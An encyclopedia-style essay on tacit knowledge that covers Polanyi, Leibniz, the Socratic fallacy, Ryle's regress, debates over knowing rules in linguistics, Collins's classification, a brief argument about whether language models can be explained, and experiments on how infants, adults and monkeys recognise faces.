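# Tacit knowledge: what an agent acts on but cannot state

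## What it means to know something you cannot state

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that an agent acts on but cannot adequately state. The usual examples are riding a bicycle, speaking a first language and recognising a face. The idea's main promoter in the twentieth century was Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher of science, whose slogan was that "we can know more than we can tell". Psychologists, neurologists and sociologists have since studied it, and artificial intelligence researchers have encountered it again in machines that learn from examples.

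A woman walks through a train station and her son picks her out of the crowd at once. Downes (2017), who uses this scene to explain what knowing is, holds that the recognition is involuntary and does not depend on any rule, essential feature or chain of inference. Whether or not that is right, the son can say "That is my mother" as soon as he sees her, and this is an ordinary sentence that is either true or false. He has trouble when someone asks him a further question, and people tend to confuse several such questions with one another.

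Asked how they recognized a friend, most people can mention her walk, perhaps, or something about her face, but little else. Polanyi (1962) observed in *Tacit Knowing* that people also recognize moods in each other's faces with only a vague idea of the signs they rely on.

Describing her so that a stranger could find her is different from naming the cues by which the son recognises her. He might be unable to name any of those cues and still give the stranger useful details (red coat, walking stick, arriving on the 10:40). Or he might name his cues correctly and still not help the stranger, because, as Polanyi pointed out, almost any description of a person also fits millions of others whom we would never confuse with her. Photographs can also fall short. Polanyi tells how Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice called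 Gold, and recognised him only on seeing a film of him walking about. If a genuine photograph can leave an acquaintance unsure, the failure of a written description does not by itself show a limit specific to language.

The friend might instead want to know how recognition works. Downes answers that years of seeing his mother have built up a pattern of connections in the son's brain, which her appearance sets off. Even if Downes is right, a son who learns this recognises his mother no better than before, and still cannot say what it was about her face. According to Polanyi, a cyclist may also be entirely wrong about how he keeps his balance and still go on cycling. People normally don't know how their own bodies work, and being unable to tell from the inside how they digest bread does not make digestion a kind of knowledge.

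Finally, a person might be unable to report that they know anything at all. This is not true of the son in the station, who could easily say that he knew. Nor is it true of Polanyi in a passage quoted in *Tacit knowledge* (Thornton, 2020). He picks out his own raincoat among twenty others and cannot say clearly how he recognises it, but he can say that he knows how to. *Unconscious knowledge* (Augusto, 2011) uses its title for cases in which performance on a task is the only sign of the knowledge, and the people who have it are unaware of drawing on it. One example is a patient with blindsight, a condition in which brain damage leaves someone reporting that they see nothing in part of their visual field. When forced to guess, the patient correctly identifies a cross on a screen, but cannot say "I see a cross". Augusto also lists judging faces and riding a bicycle as common examples, but adds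 that the label suits the clinical cases better. This may be because people who can judge faces or ride a bicycle can, like Polanyi, say that they know how to.

### Declarative, procedural and tacit

Declarative knowledge is knowledge that an agent can express in sentences that are true or false, such as a pharmacist's knowledge of what a drug does. Procedural knowledge is an agent's ability to do something, whether or not the agent can describe it. The article *Cognitive foundations of organizational learning* gives the examples of a sculptor carving stone and an interpreter translating as a speaker talks.

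Procedural knowledge and tacit knowledge are different categories, since some cases belong to one but not the other. Augusto comes close to equating them when he describes procedural knowledge as, in principle, not verbalisable.

A beginner types slowly but can tell you where each key is, having just looked for it, so the beginner's ability is not tacit. A skilled typist has the same ability but no longer relies on statements about where the keys are. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, discusses the sociologist Harry Collins's observation that skilled typists slow down if they consciously follow the rules they started with.

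Tacit knowledge need not be a skill. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein compares knowing how many feet high Mont Blanc is, how the word "game" is used, and how a clarinet sounds. He suggests that someone surprised that a person can know a thing and not be able to say it is probably thinking of the mountain and certainly not of the clarinet. A person can know how a clarinet sounds without being able to play one. This knowledge might still count as procedural, as an ability to recognise clarinets, but a person can also call the sound to mind with no clarinet in the room, and it would be odd to describe that as a technique. The word "game" falls between the other two cases. Most people can say a good deal about it and give many examples without arriving at a definition that covers chess, football and patience.

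Then there is the reverse case, where someone has the sentence and lacks the ability. Polanyi published a rule for staying upright on a bicycle, which Thornton quotes by way of Collins. A rider who is tipping at an angle α should steer into a curve on that side, with a radius r that depends on the speed v:

r ∝ v² / α

To stay balanced on a bicycle, a rider should steer a curve that is four times as wide at twice the speed and half as wide at twice the tilt. Someone can learn this rule in a minute and recite it correctly but still be unable to ride. Collins remarks that no human can ride by following the formula, though a robot with faster reactions might. Similarly, Polanyi says that the symptoms medical students learn from textbooks are useless to them until they have learnt to apply that knowledge at the bedside. Educators use the term "inert" for knowledge that a student can state but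 not apply.

So the ability to do something and the ability to state how it is done can each exist without the other. Psychologists call this a dissociation, meaning that knowledge shows up on one measure but not on another.

The word "adequately" in the definition of tacit knowledge is of some importance too, because everyone can describe their mother to some extent. Whether a description is adequate depends on who is listening and what they need to do with it. A description good enough for a relative meeting her train may be useless to a stranger.

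### Leibniz's distinction

The idea is much older than Polanyi's term for it. In 1684 the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, in *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth, and Ideas*, sorted knowledge by what the knower can do with it. Knowledge is clear if it is enough to recognise the thing, and obscure if it is not, as when someone remembers seeing a flower but could not tell it from similar ones. Clear knowledge is distinct if the knower can list the marks that set the thing apart from everything else, and confused if not. Confused knowledge in this sense can still be reliable, since a person can recognise red every time without being able to list its marks.

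Leibniz's example of distinct knowledge is the assayer's knowledge of gold. The assayer can give someone else a list of marks and tests, such as weight, colour and behaviour in aqua fortis (nitric acid). Leibniz contrasts this with our knowledge of colours, smells and tastes, and with the judgement of painters and other artists. Artists can often tell correctly whether a work is done well or badly but, as in the station example, cannot state their grounds. When asked for a reason, they can say only that the bad work lacks "something, I know not what".

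Like the painter, the assayer relies on knowledge he cannot state. He lists yellowness among the marks of gold, but he cannot say by what marks he recognises yellowness. Leibniz calls such knowledge distinct but inadequate. Knowledge is adequate when every mark has itself been fully analysed, and Leibniz doubts whether humans have any perfect example of this, though knowledge of numbers comes close. If he is right, people who use a list of marks must still recognise some of those marks without being able to say how. The list is useful because most people can already see yellow, but very few can see that a lump of metal is gold.

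Leibniz also thought that the missing list exists. He argued that the notion of red must be composite, since red has causes. At the end of the essay he says that when we perceive a colour or a smell, we perceive shapes and motions that are too many and too tiny for the mind to attend to each. He compares this to the green that people see in a fine mixture of yellow and blue powder. Downes, by contrast, holds that no features or rules that could be listed lie behind the recognition of the mother.

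Neither argument is conclusive. A colour can have complicated causes without a person's knowledge of it having matching parts. And even if recognition depends on a network of connections, as Downes says, that network may still respond to definite features that nobody has named. If there is a list of such features, someone with better instruments than introspection might recover it and teach from it. Otherwise, the only way to pass the knowledge on is to give learners the experience themselves.

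### Why the words might be missing

Several explanations are in play, and the evidence from people and machines bears on them differently.

- The agent never learned it in words, as children do not learn the grammar of their first language in words.
- The agent once had it in words, and practice made it automatic.
- It involves more quantities than the vocabulary has terms for, which was roughly Leibniz's view of colour.
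- The agent stores it somewhere that the processes producing speech cannot reach.
- The hearer lacks the experience that the words would have to call on. Leibniz's example is explaining red to a blind man.

More than one of these explanations can hold in a single case, but they predict different things. If practice made the knowledge automatic, the same person could have stated it years ago, and a beginner still can. If there are too many quantities to describe, a long description should help the stranger in the station more than a short one, and a film should help more than either. If there is a barrier between storage and speech, the person should fail to report even something that takes one short word, like the cross on the screen. If the problem lies with the hearer, a different hearer should understand the same description, as when "she looks just like her sister" is useless to a stranger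 but very helpful to someone who has met the sister.

People might later be able to state knowledge that they have never put into words. Polanyi accepts that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill. His point is that people had the skill before any such study, when they could not have said what those acts were.

### Cannot say and will not say

All of these explanations assume that the person would tell if they could, which is often false. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins sets aside knowledge that is tacit "for no deep reason". The knower may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that the learner needs to hear it. Collins began his career by studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, and he later concluded that a lot of what they had failed to write down was knowledge of this kind, which someone could have stated, at least a bit at a time.

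This kind feels exactly like the deeper kinds to the learner. Either way, written instructions are not enough, and the learner has to spend time with someone who knows. Collins thinks this is probably why nobody had separated the kinds before.

Some people also have an interest in keeping the line between tacit and explicit knowledge unclear. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, argues that this blurred line has served as a strategic resource in labour conflicts and in efforts to preserve professional autonomy. For example, if an employer wants to write down how a craftsman does his job and then hire someone cheaper to do it, the craftsman has good reason to insist that the job can't be written down, which may be true.

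A person is unable to state something they know if no question, reward or amount of patience would get them to state it adequately. If something would, they haven't stated it for another reason, perhaps because they refuse to or just because nobody has asked.

The basic test for tacit knowledge compares what a person can do with what he can report. For example, an experimenter could ask a man to find his mother in a crowd of a hundred people, then have him write a description of her and count how often strangers can find her with it. Guessing would succeed one time in a hundred. If the man is nearly always right and the strangers do little better than guessing, he knows something that his description did not convey.

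The result establishes only this, however. He may have left things out because they seemed too obvious to mention, because he was unsure of them, because he was bored, or because he lacked the terms. Thornton imagines someone who recognizes a raincoat by its sleeve and shoulder and doesn't know a tailor's words for them, but could point and say "that, there". The two halves of the test also differ in difficulty, since picking a face out of a crowd is easier than composing a portrait from nothing.

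What people report about their knowledge is indirect evidence of it, just as their performance is. The memory researcher Larry Squire contrasted declarative memory, which concerns recollection, with non-declarative memory, which concerns changes in behaviour. *A neurobiology of learning beyond the declarative non-declarative distinction* objects that experimenters also use behaviour to check recollection, since they accept that people remember an episode when they can correctly describe its context. A report is itself behaviour, and it can be wrong even when the performance is right, as when a cyclist who balances well sincerely explains how he does it and gets it backwards.

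One adequate description shows that a person can state what he knows, but repeated failure to give one does not show that he cannot. An experimenter can try to draw out the knowledge by paying for good descriptions, asking about one feature at a time, letting the person point, or offering a choice of answers instead of a blank page. Each method that fails strengthens the case that the person cannot state what he knows.

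## Philosophical arguments about whether it is knowledge

### The demand for a definition

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone can know something without being able to say it. In Plato's *Laches*, Socrates gets Laches, an Athenian general, to agree that people can say what they know, then asks him what courage is. Laches answers that a courageous man stays at his post and fights. Socrates replies that Scythian horsemen fight while running away, and that the Spartans at Plataea fled from the Persians, then turned and won the battle. Laches next suggests that courage is endurance of the soul, but soon admits that endurance can be foolish. By the end he is annoyed with himself because he still thinks he knows what courage is but can't put it into words.

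The argument against him is short:

1. Anyone who knows what courage is can say what it is.
2. Laches cannot say what it is.
3. So Laches does not know what courage is.

The conclusion follows if the first step is true, but the dialogue itself contains some evidence against that step. Socrates remarks that anyone who saw him and Laches in action would say they had courage, but anyone who had just heard them discuss it would not. Having courage is different from knowing what it is, but Laches had also been in battle with Socrates and could tell that he was brave, which looks like at least some knowledge of courage.

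In 1966 the philosopher Peter Geach named this way of arguing the "Socratic fallacy". Wolfsdorf (2004), in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, quotes his reply that "we know heaps of things without being able to define the terms" we use for them. Geach thought that examples are sometimes more useful than a definition, and that people without a definition can look for one by starting from examples they agree on. Socrates and Laches do this, since the Scythians count against the first definition only because both men already regard them as brave.

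In Plato's defense, William Prior points out in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* that Plato connected *episteme* (knowledge) with *logos* (an account or explanation). On that understanding, Laches can give as many examples of courage as he likes, but he doesn't know that they are genuine until he has a general account. Wolfsdorf, who thinks Plato did mean Socrates to hold this strict view, notes that in the *Crito* Socrates is firmly convinced that escaping from prison would be unjust, but doesn't claim to know it. So Plato allows that a person can be right without being able to explain why, but he would not call this knowledge.

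This makes the dispute partly about the word "knowledge", but using the word strictly, so that knowing requires a definition, would seem to leave people knowing very little. A definition consists of more words. If nobody knows that a lump is gold without defining gold, then presumably nobody knows that it is yellow without defining yellow, and Leibniz's assayer had no definition of yellow. Wolfsdorf suggests that Socrates may have meant his demand for definitions to apply only to virtue and its parts. The demand is more reasonable there, since a man who gives advice on how to bring up other people's sons ought to be able to explain it.

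### Ryle's regress

A similar difficulty arises for action. Gilbert Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked the idea that people act intelligently only when they first consult a proposition, such as a rule or a maxim, about what to do. His main argument goes like this:

1. Suppose an action is intelligent only if the agent first considers a proposition about how to do it, and considers it intelligently.
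2. Considering a proposition is also something people do, and they can do it intelligently or stupidly.
3. So the agent must first intelligently consider another proposition, about how to consider the first, and before that another.
4. Nobody could ever begin. But people do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

Ryle compares this to a world where nobody has money, so nobody can borrow any. In *Acting Automatically*, Hertzberg (2023) gives a more everyday example. Following an instruction sheet takes some skill, such as knowing how to use a screwdriver, and following a second sheet on how to follow the first would take skill too.

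Ryle also imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them and can recite them on demand. He may still play badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or can't work out how to apply it. Ryle makes the same point with a puzzle of Lewis Carroll's. A pupil understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but fails to see that the conclusion follows. His teacher gives him a further premise, that if the original premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this and still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. More premises of that kind won't help, since he lacks the ability to infer a conclusion from premises.

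Ryle is at best a partial ally of people who believe in knowledge that nobody can state, though they sometimes treat him as one of their own. He held that it is always possible in principle, if not in practice, to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. He also did not want to credit the untaught chess player with "implicit" knowledge of the maxims. He called that a shuffle, because a person could have all those maxims implicitly and still play like a fool.

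### Knowing that this is the way

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied to Ryle in *Knowing How* (2001). They read his regress argument as relying on two premises. The first is that whenever people do something, they use knowledge of how to do it. The second is that whenever people use their knowledge of a fact, they first contemplate the proposition. Digestion is a counterexample to the first, since people digest food without knowing how to. Ryle could limit the first premise to intentional actions, but the second still faces a counterexample. A man leaving a room turns the doorknob and pushes, using his knowledge that doors open this way without separately contemplating it. In *Know How* (2011), Stanley develops this reply, holding that knowing a fact need not involve any contemplation.

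The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* entry reports that philosophers still disagree about how to reconstruct Ryle's regress argument. The two sides may partly be arguing about different claims. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* says that by knowing-that, Ryle meant in this argument considering instructions in order to guide one's actions. The regress seems to refute the view that all skill works that way, but Stanley and Williamson don't hold that view, so it does not refute theirs.

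Stanley and Williamson hold that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact about a way of doing it. Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. But Hannah might watch John cycle past, correctly think "that is a way for me to ride a bicycle", and fall off as soon as she tries. Stanley and Williamson therefore add that she must know the fact "under a practical mode of presentation" (summarised in Bzdak 2008), meaning that she thinks of the way of riding in a manner suited to doing it. They draw an analogy with a man who mistakes a mirror for a window and sees somebody whose trousers are on fire. He knows that that man's trousers are burning, but he does nothing about his own until he realises that he is the man he sees.

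The mirror example shows that one fact can affect a person differently depending on how he thinks of it. It is less clear that Hannah is missing a way of thinking of a fact. Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that the added condition does not adequately solve the problem that a person could seemingly know that a particular way of moving is a way to swim and still not know how to swim. Unless someone can explain what a practical mode of presentation is without mentioning the ability to swim, the account seems to reintroduce that ability under another name. Navarro (2021) describes the 2001 proposal in *Knowing how to* as highly contested, with alternatives on both sides.

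If Stanley and Williamson are right, a cyclist who can only say "I do it this way" while riding has expressed a fact she knows in a true sentence. Her knowledge is then declarative by the usual definition. But the sentence is useful only to someone who is watching her and can pick out what matters from everything else she is doing. So her knowledge might be knowledge of a fact and still be tacit, because she cannot state it adequately.

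Thornton (2020), in *Tacit knowledge second stab*, builds his own account on cases such as a cook who makes a béchamel sauce by eye and stops adding milk when the sauce reaches "that degree of stiffness". He counts this as knowledge because she understands dilution and thickening, but she can't specify the stiffness in general terms away from the pan. He also mentions Polynesian navigators who crossed two or three hundred miles of open sea in small canoes but could not say, on dry land, how they did it.

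### Polanyi on parts and wholes

Polanyi's explanation of why people cannot tell what they know is about attention. When a man recognises a face, he attends to the person and relies on the features. Polanyi calls the first kind of awareness "focal" and the second "subsidiary". A blind man learning to use a stick at first feels it jerking against his palm, and with practice he feels objects at its far end instead. He still depends on the jerks, but he no longer attends to them. From here Polanyi argues as follows:

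1. People can tell what they attend to.
2. In recognising or doing something, they rely on particulars in order to attend to a whole.
3. They cannot rely on a particular in this way and at the same time attend to it exclusively.
4. So they cannot, while doing so, tell what the particulars are.

To support the third step, he invites readers to say "table" twenty times while attending to the sound and the movement of their lips, until the word loses its meaning. Similarly, a batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball.

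Even if every step is right, the conclusion applies only during the performance. The son in the station could recognise his mother first and study her nose afterwards. Polanyi accepts that people can make their knowledge less tacit by switching attention this way, though he adds that a feature looks different once they isolate it. Thornton also doubts the second step, because he sees no reason why people must always recognise a thing by relying on something else about it. Someone who recognises a patch of colour may not be relying on anything else. Polanyi supposes that in such cases people have subsidiary awareness of traces in their own brains, but Thornton finds this implausible.

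Polanyi's readers disagree about whether he meant that this knowledge is hard to tell or impossible to tell. Malik (2021), in *Tacit Knowing: What It Is and Why It Matters*, uses Georg Hans Neuweg's distinction between a weak concept, on which the knower cannot state the knowledge but an outside observer can, and a strong one, on which nobody can under any circumstances. The weak concept fits a cyclist who unknowingly follows a rule that a physicist can write down. Malik attributes the strong concept to Polanyi. *Tacit Knowledge: Making It Explicit*, a guide published by the London School of Economics, finds that he shifts between the two. He wrote that people can rarely specify the rules of a skill completely, and then only after extensive research, which implies that sometimes they can.

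In the 1962 paper, though, Polanyi explains that a teacher can give instructions or point at examples, but the pupil has to work out for himself what the teacher means. If he succeeds, he has discovered something that the teacher was unable to tell him. Extra instruction can't remove this step, because the pupil has to interpret that too. But the same is true when someone is told the height of Mont Blanc, since the hearer has to understand what a foot is and which mountain the speaker means. Polanyi accepts this and concludes that "all understanding is tacit". That seems right, but it can't explain why a stranger can use the assayer's list of tests but not the son's description of his mother, since both depend on the hearer's understanding. The more modest claim that some things are hard to tell is the one relevant to that difference.

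An observer can also easily report some things that the knower never could. Polanyi cites an experiment in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. Shifting their attention would not have helped them report it. The experimenters, who amplified the electrical signal from the muscle a million times, could say exactly what the subjects were doing.

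### Having a rule and merely fitting one

Most English speakers will shorten "Who do you want to see?" to "Who do you wanna see?" but will reject "Who do you wanna win?", and few can say why. The linguist Noam Chomsky held that speakers tacitly know the rules of their grammar, and that children start out with tacit knowledge of principles common to all languages. This is a stronger claim than that people can speak, because it credits them with knowing particular rules they have never heard of.

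Jerry Fodor defended this sort of claim in a 1968 paper on the appeal to tacit knowledge in psychology. He pictured a little man in the head who ties a person's shoes by looking up the instructions and carrying them out one at a time. Nobody believes in the little man, but Fodor thought something like the instructions must be there. *Tacit Knowledge: Making It Explicit* sets out his reasoning, which comes to roughly this:

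1. If an organism knows how to do something, there is an answer to the question of how one does it, whether or not the organism can give the answer.
2. A machine that simulates the organism does the thing by following a program, and people can translate the program into sentences.
3. Like effects have like causes.
4. So the organism follows the same instructions, and it tacitly knows what they say.

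The guide objects to the third step, and I think anyone who has opened two watches would.

W. V. Quine pointed out that linguists can write two different sets of grammatical rules that allow exactly the same sentences. A speaker's behaviour then fits both sets, and it is unclear what would make it true that one set guides her rather than the other.

Stephen Stich, in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), argued that the states that store these rules are not beliefs. People can usually become aware of what they believe, and they can combine one belief with almost any other to reach new conclusions. Suppose a student's language system uses a certain rule, and she believes that if that rule belongs to English grammar, then Chomsky is mistaken. She will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule only helps her to understand sentences. If knowledge requires belief, she does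 not know the rule.

Thomas Nagel objected to Chomsky on similar grounds. According to Malik, Nagel thought that a speaker who knows a rule must in principle be able to recognise it as her own when someone shows it to her, and speakers cannot do this with the abstract principles of universal grammar. He suggested that language learning might be an automatic process, like digestion. Malik replies that such a condition would also exclude knowledge by acquaintance, such as knowing what a melody sounds like, which philosophers usually accept as knowledge.

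Gareth Evans agreed with Stich that these states are not beliefs. A man who believes a substance is poisonous can avoid it, feed it to an enemy, or take tiny doses to build up immunity, while a rat that has learned to avoid the substance can only avoid it. But in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), Evans argued that there can be a fact about which rules a speaker uses.

He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence joins one name to one predicate, as in "Ann runs", so there are 100 sentences. One speaker might have a separate entry for the meaning of each sentence. Another might have an entry for each of the 20 words, plus a general rule that a sentence is true if the predicate applies to the thing named. Both speakers understand all 100 sentences, so no test of what they currently understand will tell them apart, but they differ in what happens when something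 changes.

| Change | 100 separate entries | 20 reusable entries and a rule |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker learns an eleventh name from one sentence | She understands that sentence and must learn the other nine | She understands all ten sentences with the name |
| She loses one entry | She loses 1 sentence | She loses 10 sentences |
| She finds out that "Ann" refers to someone else | She must correct ten entries | She corrects one entry |

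Evans proposed that the second speaker tacitly knows what "Ann" means if a single underlying state causally explains her understanding of all ten sentences containing "Ann". Martin Davies later generalised the idea, requiring that wherever a theory uses one rule to derive several results, the speaker has one causal state that plays a part in all the corresponding abilities. This answers Quine, because two grammars that allow the same sentences can require different causes inside the speaker.

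Patterns of learning and loss are evidence for such a state, but they can mislead. A speaker might have 100 separate entries grouped by name in the brain, so that one small injury wipes out everything about Ann. Or she might learn through reusable entries and, after years of practice, store the common sentences whole. She would then look like a speaker with reusable entries while learning, and like one with separate entries after an injury. In an artificial network, researchers can alter the internal states directly and see which abilities change.

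The criterion also leaves open whether having a rule amounts to knowing it. A pocket calculator may well use the same adding circuit for every sum, but few people would say that it knows arithmetic. Evans and Davies supply a way to find out which rule an agent uses, if any. Someone who wants to count having the rule as knowledge needs a further reason, such as that the rule contributes to something the agent plainly knows, like what "Ann runs" means.

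### What could be put into words

Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), sorts tacit knowledge by what prevents people from stating it. He calls knowledge that is tacit "for no deep reason" relational tacit knowledge. It includes knowledge left unstated through secrecy or oversight, as well as the knowledge of a storeman who knows where everything in the warehouse is but has never had a good enough reason to write a list. People could put any one piece of this knowledge into words, though perhaps not all of it at once.

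Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, depends on human bodies and brains. People can state the rule for balancing but cannot ride by following it. People acquire collective tacit knowledge by living in a society. Collins's example is cycling in traffic, where the rider has to judge what drivers in that particular city expect of him. Collins thinks nobody knows how to write this down.

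Thornton recounts a case of Wittgenstein's in which a teacher trains a pupil to add two each time. The pupil does well up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, insisting that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can offer another explanation, but the pupil could misunderstand that one too. From this case, Collins concluded in an earlier book that something unstated, which members of a society share, must fill the gap between the rule and its correct use. It also enables people to tell when "2, 4, 6, 8" continues with "10, 12, 14, 16" and when with "who do we appreciate?" Thornton thinks this is a mistake. He argues that people who share a practice can follow a rule as they follow a signpost, without any hidden supplement. But he accepts that explanations work only on people with the right background, which is largely what Collins was describing.

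Language models trained on large amounts of text now handle the two continuations without difficulty. This suggests that an agent can acquire a good deal of collective knowledge without growing up in a society. It is not evidence that people can state that knowledge, because nobody wrote the models a rule for the task.

Thornton also objects that Collins classifies processes when he should classify what people know. If a food scientist writes down the exact process that the béchamel cook goes through, Collins would count the process as explicit, though the cook has learned nothing and can say no more than before. Thornton's classification is better for deciding what an agent can tell others, while Collins's is better for deciding whether anyone could ever write the instructions.

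Sceptics object to the whole concept. They say that experts call their knowledge tacit when they have never seriously tried to explain it, and that the label then discourages others from trying. Even riding a bicycle, the standard example, can be taught partly in words. A nervous beginner who hears that a moving bicycle is much harder to tip over than a stationary one may need far less practice. The sceptics also point out that what seems tacit depends on who is asking. Scaling up a recipe for more guests can look like a mysterious gift to someone who has never done it.

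The objectors are right about many cases, and Collins's relational category consists more or less of such cases. It is sensible to assume that an expert could explain more than she has, and to keep asking. But a beginner who has heard the advice still needs some practice, even one who, like Ryle's chess player, has been given all the advice there is. The objection gives no reason to think that better advice would remove that need.

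Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues for the opposite extreme. He thinks tacit knowledge is hard to write down because of its structure, not because it has too many details, as Collins and most others have assumed. His example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for the butcher's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he pushed, which depends on the earlier angle of his wrist. Cheng holds that no number of separate if-then rules can capture quantities that continuously affect one another like this.

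Cheng also offers a proof that no set of readable rules can fully explain a language model. If such a set existed, it would amount to an expert system, the type of program that engineers in the 1980s built by interviewing experts and writing down what they said. But expert systems turned out to be much weaker than language models.

The history shows that the rules engineers managed to extract were too weak, but not that every possible set of readable rules would be. A language model's program and stored numbers are already a complete set of instructions, which a computer follows exactly. People can't make much sense of them because there are billions of numbers, which seems to be a problem of quantity after all.

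The argument about Cook Ding has a similar weakness, because mathematics can describe quantities that continuously affect one another. Polanyi's bicycle rule, for example, relates speed, tilt and the curve of the wheel in a single line. But Cheng is right that such dependence makes lists of rules much longer. Suppose a butcher has to consider ten conditions, each with ten possible values. If he could adjust for each condition separately, a manual would need 10 × 10 = 100 lines. If the right cut depends on the whole combination, and there is no simpler pattern, the manual would need 10¹⁰, or ten billion. A formula might reduce that to one line again, but someone would have to find it, and the apprentice would have to be able to use it while cutting.

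## Experiments on recognising and describing faces

### Before language

Babies recognise their mothers long before they can describe anybody. In 1980 Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer gave newborns a pacifier that controlled a sound recording, and the babies changed how they sucked in order to hear their own mother reading a nursery rhyme. *Mothers say “baby” and their newborns do not choose to listen* points out that these newborns had spent at most 12 hours with their mothers since birth, so they had probably learned the voice in the womb. This is plausible, since according to *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* the pitch, rhythm and stress of speech carry through the uterus. But when the mothers in a later experiment said only the word "baby", newborns did not choose to listen. Perhaps one word is too short a sample of a voice.

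Newborns also look longer at their mother's face than at a stranger's. When Ian Bushnell and colleagues tested two-day-olds in 1989, they masked the women's smell with a strong scent, and the babies still looked longer at their mothers. Without the scent, the babies might have been going by smell. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* reports that breastfed two-week-olds prefer their own mother's smell to another woman's, and *Eye-Catching Odors* reports that four-month-olds looked longer at a photograph of a face when they could smell their mother.

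These babies' recognition seems to be fairly crude. *Infant visual preference for the mother's face* describes an experiment in which the preference disappeared when the researchers masked the outer contour of the head and left only the eyes, nose and mouth visible. In another experiment, six-month-olds could tell their mother from a stranger who looked different, but showed no sign of doing so when the stranger looked similar.

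So recognising a person does not require words. But a newborn who recognises its mother by the outline of her hair is using a feature that an adult could describe quite well. The baby can't state what it knows because it can't talk yet, and this tells us little about whether adults could put their own knowledge of faces into words.

### How many faces people know

Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton (2018), in *How many faces do people know?*, asked 25 people to spend an hour listing everyone they knew personally whose face they could picture or would recognise, and another hour listing famous people. Participants could give a description such as "school janitor" if they didn't know the name. They listed 362 acquaintances and 290 famous people on average, and were still adding names when the time ran out. The researchers estimated from the rate at which participants were slowing down that they would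 have listed about 940 people in total with unlimited time.

The same people then looked at two photographs each of 3,441 public figures. They recognised between four and five times as many of these faces as they had listed. Scaling up the totals in that proportion gave about 4,200 known faces per person, which the researchers rounded up to 5,000 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Everyone they tested fell between 1,000 and 10,000. (In a survey of people with lifelong face blindness, *This condition impacts every aspect of my life*, the median number was seven.)

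People therefore cannot list most of the faces they know, let alone describe them. They lack recall rather than language, since a name or the word "janitor" would have been enough to list a face. Seeing the face brings back knowledge that they could not recall in an hour of trying.

Jenkins and colleagues counted a face as known only if the participant recognised it in both photographs, because people recognise a friend despite a change of lighting, angle or haircut, but two photographs of a stranger can easily look like two different people. In the Glasgow Face Matching Test, people look at two good photographs side by side and say whether they show the same person. Tyler, Towler and colleagues (2022), in *Let's talk about faces*, gave the test to 102 students, who were right 81% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The stranger whom the son sends to meet his mother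 would therefore have some trouble recognising her even from a photograph.

### A code for faces in monkeys

Leibniz suspected that when people perceive something they cannot analyse, they are responding to many small features at once. Neuroscientists have found something like this in macaques. Several small regions of the macaque brain, called face patches, contain cells that respond much more to faces than to other things.

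Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, wanted to find out what each of these cells measures. They built a "face space", in which every face is a point whose coordinates are measurements of the face. Half of the space's 50 dimensions described shape, such as the width of the face and the height of the eyes, and half described appearance, such as skin texture (Olena, *Primates Use Simple Code to Recognize Faces*). They generated 2,000 faces from points in this space and recorded the cells' activity while monkeys looked at the faces.

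Each cell's firing rate turned out to depend on the face's position along a single line, or axis, through the space:

r = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₅₀f₅₀ + c₀

Here r is the firing rate, the f's are the 50 measurements of the face, and the c's are fixed weights that differ from cell to cell.

For example, suppose only two measurements mattered, the spacing of the eyes and the roundness of the chin, each scored so that an average face gets zero. One cell fires at a rate of 20 + 3 × spacing + 4 × roundness. It fires at 32 both for a face with a spacing of 4 and an average chin and for a face with average spacing and a roundness of 3, so its firing rate doesn't distinguish them. A second cell, firing at 20 + 4 × spacing − 3 × roundness, gives 36 for the first face and 11 for the second. Chang and Tsao confirmed the prediction about single cells by making faces that looked drastically different but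 drew identical responses from the same cell.

The researchers also ran the calculation in reverse, using the firing of 205 cells to reconstruct the faces that the monkeys were looking at. Scientific American's *How We Save Face* describes the reconstructions as nearly indistinguishable from the photographs.

Ordinary words for faces usually pick out one part, like "snub-nosed", or give an overall impression, like "friendly". They are also imprecise, since "wide-set" covers everything from slightly wide to very wide. No language has a word for "wide-set eyes and a round chin, in the proportion three to four", and the mixtures in real cells are more complicated. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (Shi, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a cell whose responses varied along a line from faces with close-set eyes, a sharp chin, a masculine look and light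 skin to faces with wide-set eyes, a round chin, a feminine look and dark skin.

Some axes come close to having names. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (2021), Higgins, Chang and colleagues trained an artificial network to compress pictures of faces into a few separate factors, and found that some of these matched individual monkey cells. One cell's activity followed gender and another's followed whether the face was smiling. But when 300 people chose labels for the network's factors from a list of 17, only 32% on average agreed on the most popular label, compared with 12% by chance. Agreement ranged from 11% for the least clear factor to 70% for the clearest.

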